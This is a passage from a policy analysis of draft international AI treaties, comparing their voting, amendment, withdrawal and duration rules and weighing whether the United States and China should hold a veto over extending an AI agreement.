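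But the treaty text in the proposal's appendix omits that condition and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments. If governments adopted the text as written, the United States could probably amend the treaty alone in the project's early years and remove any protections the other founders had negotiated. The omission is probably an oversight, because it defeats one of the proposal's main aims, which is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

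Forethought also proposes some physical protection for the other founders, in case the United States tries to take over the data centres after the project has built AGI, when a voting rule alone might not stop it. Only half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models and split them between the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them.

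Forethought gives the United States a majority of the equity because it thinks the United States would not join otherwise. It thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is American control of AGI, by either the government or private companies, so even giving four founders the power to block major decisions would be an improvement. It acknowledges that the group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a wider group may not be feasible.

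The treaty in the appendix is temporary. Members must make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever is earlier. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when they had developed AGI. The text does not specify what majority the permanent arrangements need, or whether the interim treaty continues if members miss the deadline. If the permanent arrangements count as an amendment, the United States could block them. It would then keep its majority if the interim treaty continued, but lose the whole arrangement if the treaty lapsed.

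### The drafts compared

| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the training limit | United States and China together | Majority of a 15-member council | Majority of votes, so the United States alone |
| Who must accept an amendment | United States and China | Every party, though silence can count as consent | Two thirds of votes |
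| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Until five years after AGI, or 2045 |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, giving up large chip clusters | 12 months' notice, giving up large chip clusters | No rule |

The last column follows the text in Forethought's appendix. Its training limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the other two drafts, and members could exceed it with the project's approval.

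An earlier and much shorter draft treaty, which would also ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, does not address most of these questions. It would enter into force after any two states had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. Its parties would meet every year to review the limit, but the draft does not specify how they would vote, and it has no clause on amendment or duration. The Vienna Convention's default rules on amendment would therefore apply, and a state that leads in AI development could keep the old terms by not accepting new ones.

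### What the United States and China have agreed

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to much less than any of these drafts would require. At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November.

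The announcement did not say when the channel would open or which incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had established their AI dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

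Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The evidence for the specific military commitment is therefore mainly Bessent's description.

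The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The US and Chinese governments have announced no voting rule or end date. An arrangement between two states hardly needs a voting rule, because neither can change the terms without the other. It might need one if other countries joined, and China may not want to limit it to two states. China's foreign ministry supports a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

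The announcements resemble the early steps of one path Scher and colleagues describe for reaching their agreement. On that path, the two leaders first issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI. Their governments then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. So far the two governments have agreed on an incident channel and, if Bessent's account is right, on one restriction on military use, but they have not announced any plan to share information about training runs.

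The United States and China may not go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what their current relationship allows, partly because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

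## Should extending an AI agreement require the consent of the leading developer states?

Extending an AI agreement probably should not require the consent of the leading developer states, as long as they can withdraw on reasonable terms. An agreement to limit AI would need both the United States and China, but a veto over extension would let either one end the agreement for everybody, and it wouldn't keep either of them in. A veto is easier to justify if leaving has severe consequences, as it would under the two MIRI drafts. None of the published drafts has a vote on extension, so any answer relies on inference from older treaties and from data on who builds AI.

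### Linking companies to states

Only states can be parties to a treaty, so a treaty that gives rights to leading developer states needs a rule for deciding which state each AI company belongs to. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each system to a country by the location of the main organisation that its authors work for. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, credits Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and the United Kingdom, because the company has its headquarters in London and an American owner. If a treaty did the same, rather than counting only the parent company, the United Kingdom could be a leading developer state with its own veto.

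A list of states would at least stay current longer than a list of companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

### A named pair

The simplest list would name the United States and China. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data, shows the two countries accounting for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. (The estimates have gaps. Epoch lists the training computation of several leading Google and Anthropic models as unknown.)

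Naming the United States and China in the agreement would have the same weakness as the UN Charter's list of permanent members. If a third country caught up, adding it would require an amendment, which either of the two could presumably block.

It would also leave out Taiwan, on which any limit on AI chips depends. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A test based on AI models or installed computing power would probably miss Taiwan too, because its importance lies in manufacturing. Better drafting alone would not solve this, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state and China would object to giving it a vote.

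### A capability test

A treaty could instead designate every state whose best model comes close to the best in the world, for example by scoring within 10 per cent of it. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in September 2026 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public set of tests, and a model from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4, so China would qualify on that test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the best Chinese model had 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the best American one had 65. That gap of 28 per cent would exclude China.

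The answer can also change within months on a single test. The analysts whose figures Mint reported put the LiveBench gap at 15 per cent early in 2026 and 9 per cent in May, so under a 10 per cent rule China would have gained a veto by May. The rankings of individual models change even faster. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The people who run a test can also change it. Tom's Hardware noted that Artificial Analysis had recently revised its methods, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added.

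Measuring the gap in months would not settle the matter either. DeepSeek said that its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. A rule that designated states within six months of the frontier would therefore include China on DeepSeek's figure and exclude it on CAISI's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one. China would be very unlikely to let an American agency decide whether it had a veto.

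The result also depends on the subject of the test. The Decoder reported that V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. Kimi K3 was further behind in cyberattacks. When the British and American testing institutes had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which would have been difficult without the companies' help. A treaty body would need the same access to every developer's models, including unreleased ones.

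### A share of computing power

Computing power sounds easier to measure than capability. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If a treaty designated every state with at least 10 per cent, China would be roughly at the threshold.

Other measures give different figures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's present share at around 11 per cent, measured by the electricity the chips use, and assumes it will reach about 15 per cent by 2031. An older Epoch AI dataset on large clusters of chips put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025. Because these figures measure different things, they do not show that China's share has fallen since then, but a treaty would have to choose one measure.

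It would also have to decide which country a chip's computing power counts toward. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. The chips would count toward Malaysia's total by location, the United States' by ownership and China's by use. This problem is common because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that companies can use many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services, so a system's location may not show who is using it. Chinese companies have long rented computing power elsewhere in Asia, and the US government recently tightened its rules on the practice.

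The figures for China are especially uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its numbers for Chinese computing power as lower bounds because so little information is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total.

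If the median estimate of smuggling is right, China has the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, of which about 1.3 million were not smuggled. The low and high estimates put the total at 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share could be roughly 9 to 17 per cent. If decisions required 85 per cent of votes weighted by computing power, a state would need more than 15 per cent to block them. China's veto could therefore depend on how many smuggled chips it had, and it would have to admit to having them before they could count.

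### One vote under four rules

Suppose an AI agreement has thirty parties and its first term is about to end. Twenty-six parties, including the United States, vote to extend it, and four, including China, vote against.

| Rule | Result | What China could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority needed to extend | Agreement continues | Withdraw |
| Majority including the United States and China needed to extend | Agreement lapses | End the agreement for everybody |
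| Majority including the United States and China needed to end it | Agreement continues | Withdraw, or keep the agreement in force when others want to end it |
| 85 per cent of votes weighted by computing power needed to extend | Depends on the shares | Block the extension if it has more than 15 per cent |

The second and third rules designate the same two states and differ only in the default outcome. China's refusal ends the agreement under the second rule, while under the third the agreement would continue even without a vote, because only four parties want to end it. China might also find the third rule useful later, because it could keep the agreement in force even if 26 parties wanted to end it.

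For the weighted vote, assume that the United States has 70 per cent of the computing power, China 15 per cent and the other 28 parties 15 per cent between them. China cannot block the extension alone, because the other parties together have exactly the 85 per cent needed to pass it. But three of the 28 also oppose it. If those three have any computing power, the supporters have less than 85 per cent and the extension fails. With 16 per cent, China could block it alone.

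These shares would also let the United States and China extend the agreement by themselves, against the wishes of all the other 28 parties.

A weighted rule of this kind rewards states for building more computing power, even though the agreement is meant to limit AI. If nobody else added any chips, China could go from 15 to 16 per cent, and so gain a veto, by increasing its own computing power by 8 per cent. The United States could then remove that veto by increasing its computing power by about 10 per cent. Each country would have a reason to add chips regardless of what it wanted to use them for.

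One party could also change another's voting power through its export policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is at least as fast as an H100, so the sale would more than double the roughly 2 million H100 equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Under the weighted rule, an American decision about export licences could therefore give China a veto.

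If drafters fixed the voting weights at a past date, as the Kyoto Protocol did with 1990 emissions, no state could gain votes by building more computing power. But the weights would soon be out of date, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

### Why the leading states might need a veto

One argument for requiring consent is that a limit does little if a leading state is outside it. If the United States stopped training more capable models and China did not, Chinese developers would catch up with today's American models in about seven months, based on the average gap. On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, a practice called distillation. If distillation has been important to China's progress, an American pause would slow China down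 too, and catching up might take longer. But the United States would still be giving up its lead in return for very little.

This argument shows that both countries have to take part, but not that either needs a veto, because a veto does not make an unwilling state accept limits. In the thirty-party example, if China blocks the extension, it is free of the limits, just as it would be if it withdrew, but so are the other 29 parties. Some of them, above all the United States, may want that freedom, but they could also get it from a clause allowing any party to leave if a leading state does. The agreement could then continue for the parties that wanted to keep sharing information about incidents or inspecting one another's data centres.

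The second argument is that a veto makes joining safer. A state that gives up an advantage in AI cannot know what its rivals will have built in five years, or who will have a majority among the parties. It may be more willing to sign if it knows the others cannot extend its obligations without its consent. The Antarctic claimants' insistence on consensus gives this some support, and Forethought makes the same assumption about the United States in its plan for a joint AI project.

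The nuclear powers, however, joined the NPT without a veto over its extension. They expected to want the treaty to continue, and they kept a right to withdraw. A government that leads in AI may be less confident that it will want an AI agreement's limits to continue, but a right to withdraw would protect it in the same way.

How much protection the right to withdraw gives a state depends on the terms. Under the MIRI drafts, a state would have to give up its large chip clusters before it could leave. A leading state might well refuse to sign an agreement with those terms and no end date. If the drafters added a fixed term, a veto over extension would be that state's only way to leave without giving up its clusters, and it would probably insist on one. So drafters who make withdrawal harsher to keep states in may have to offer leading states a veto to get them to join.

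### What a veto adds to the right to withdraw

A state that can withdraw can always free itself. A veto over extension also lets it free everybody else.

| | Withdrawal | Refusing an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Who is released | The state that leaves | All parties |
| When | At any time, after a period of notice | Only when a term ends, but at once |
| Stated reason | Often required | None |
| What the others must do to keep the limits | Nothing | Negotiate and ratify a new treaty |

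The notice period matters more for AI than for most subjects. The 12 months' notice in the MIRI drafts is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models, so a state that gave notice would have to obey the limits for longer than its rival normally takes to catch up. The rival could also use that time to prepare. A state that refused an extension at the last moment would give no such warning.

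A state that leaves the NPT has to explain why. The explanation may be false, but the other parties can examine it and respond. A vote against an extension requires no explanation, and a state could present it as letting a temporary arrangement expire.

Other parties would also find it harder to organise a response if the agreement lapsed than if China withdrew. After a withdrawal, the other 29 states would still have an agreement, an inspection system and possibly an agreed set of sanctions. A lapse would end the agreement for all of them, and some might welcome that.

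But a state that blocks the extension also frees every other party from the limits, which could be a serious disadvantage for China. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China and better models, and a country that trails would usually rather see its rival's limits continue. The United States has less to fear from a world without limits, so it would probably find a veto over extension more useful than China would. This is an inference from the present gap, and it would change if China expected to overtake the United States, or if the Chinese government thought that American developers were already breaking the rules in secret.

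### The risks of a veto at renewal

A veto at every renewal would give the leading states repeated chances to ask for something in return for their consent, as Russia did before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The state that needs the agreement less would receive the concessions. Suppose that extending the agreement is worth 10 to the United States and 4 to China, and that both get nothing if it lapses. If they split the total gain of 14 equally, each ends up with 7, so the United States makes concessions worth 3 to China. If the extension is worth only 2 to China, the total is 12, each ends up with 6, and the United States makes concessions worth 4.

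China's most likely demand would be for chips. Zhipu AI, another of its leading developers, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States would then have to choose between losing the limits and easing its export controls, which would strengthen China, the other main party to the agreement.

China might demand less than this. Its threat to let the agreement lapse is credible only if it would be better off without the agreement, which is doubtful while China trails. The United States would also have a veto and could make its own demands. China could threaten to withdraw under any voting rule, so taking away its veto would reduce its leverage but not eliminate it. But a renewal date gives every state a deadline, and refusing an extension is easier than leaving an agreement that has strict conditions for withdrawal.

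A more serious objection is that a state close to a breakthrough might refuse to extend the agreement. Suppose a government believes that one more large training run would give it a decisive lead. The limits are now a greater sacrifice for it than when it signed, and they matter more to everybody else. In the bargaining example, if the extension would leave the leading state 12 worse off and the others 10 better off, the others would not be willing to offer a large enough concession, so the leading state would let the agreement lapse and start its training run the next day.

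This may become more likely. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster, and that their lead over China may be widening as a result. If that continues, a leading state could come to expect a decisive advantage within a single term of the agreement.

Such a state would probably leave or cheat anyway, but withdrawal would still give the others a warning. The state could use its veto only at the end of a term. If a breakthrough were equally likely at any time during a five-year term, the chance of its coming in the final year would be one in five. Shorter terms would raise that chance and bring more rounds of bargaining. With longer terms, more would change between votes. At the present rate of growth, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would increase almost a hundredfold in five years.

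A third objection is that most of the states that AI will affect would have no comparable say. In the thirty-party example, 28 parties could all want to keep the limits and still lose them because the United States or China did not. Forethought argues that most of the benefit of its joint AI project would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Giving that country a veto over extension would work against those limits, although Forethought's plan also gives the United States a veto over major decisions.

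The excluded states could still block an extension together. It would need a majority, so the United States and China could not prolong the agreement if 15 of the other 28 states voted against it. Some of those states may also have influence outside the vote because they supply equipment or materials for making chips. But the power to block an extension is of little use to a state that wants the limits to continue. A simple majority vote would serve that state better, although it could not stop a leading state from withdrawing.

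### Rules between a veto and a simple majority

Drafters can give the leading states some special say short of a full veto. Several rules of this kind would have produced different results in the 26 to 4 vote.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Consent needed only to loosen the limits | Agreement continues |
| Agreement continues for 12 months after a refusal | Agreement lapses a year later unless China changes its mind |
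| List of designated states renewed periodically | Depends on whether China is on the list at the time |
| Consent of at least one of the two leading states needed | Agreement continues |

The first rule would let a majority extend the agreement or tighten its limits, but would require American and Chinese consent to raise a limit or end the agreement. It deals well with the danger of a breakthrough, because a leading state could not end the limits by refusing to vote for them. It would also reassure each of the two states that the other could not gather a majority to weaken the rules. Its main weakness is that 16 parties could tighten the limits until no developer could work, and a leading state would probably not sign without protection against this. The treaty could cap how far a majority may lower a limit in a year, and keep the right to withdraw as a last resort.

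"Loosening" also needs a careful definition. If better methods make each unit of computation twice as productive, developers can do twice as much under the same limit. A majority might then see lowering the limit as maintaining the original restriction, while a leading state would see it as a new restriction. Replacing a limit on computation with a limit on capabilities would be even harder to classify.

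If a state refused to extend the agreement, keeping it in force for a short period would give the other parties warning that an immediate lapse would not. Intelsat's 60-day limit on European objections was a related device. For an AI agreement, a 12-month continuation would match the notice period in the MIRI drafts. The parties could use the time to meet the refusing state's objections or to prepare for the end of the limits. The refusing state could also prepare, by building data centres or assembling a team for a large training run, so inspections would have to continue throughout the year.

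What happens after those 12 months matters more than their length. If the agreement lapses, the refusing state still has a veto, delayed by a year. If the agreement continues for the parties that want it, refusing amounts to withdrawing with a year's notice. Letting it continue seems better, because those parties would not have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty. But the agreement would probably have to let other states leave at the same time without a penalty, since the United States might not accept limits that no longer applied to China.

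Renewing the list of designated states every few years would keep it from going out of date, as the UN Charter's list of permanent members has. The order of countries changes much more slowly than the order of models. Kimi K3 lost six places in about two months, while the United States has stayed ahead of China since 2023. A review every three years, finished well before any vote on extension, might therefore be enough. The IAEA and the ILO have had trouble keeping politics out of such reviews, and an AI agreement would probably have more trouble, because the states on its list would have a veto. At the least, states already on the list should not be able to block a change to it, and testers from several countries should do the measuring together.

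Periodic renewal would also preserve the incentive to build, because a state could earn a place on the list by adding computing power. Drafters might soften this incentive by counting only computing power that a state had opened to inspection, so a state that hid its data centres would lose influence. That would not stop anyone from building, but it would give China a reason to disclose more than it does now.

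A treaty could also require the consent of most designated states, but not all. (The ILO requires only half of its ten designated states to consent to an amendment.) With only two designated states, "most" would mean both, so the parties would have to lengthen the list. They could, for example, designate the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, and require any four of the five to agree. Neither leading state could then block an extension alone. But the United States would need only one of its three allies to block one, while China would need the United States or one of those same allies. China would probably see this as giving the other side a veto.

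With only two designated states, the alternative is to require the consent of at least one. An extension would then fail only if both the United States and China refused it, so neither could end the agreement alone. A leading state that opposed an extension could be outvoted, and would then have to rely on its right to withdraw. But the agreement could still end once neither of the main developer states supported it, and by then it would have little left to limit.
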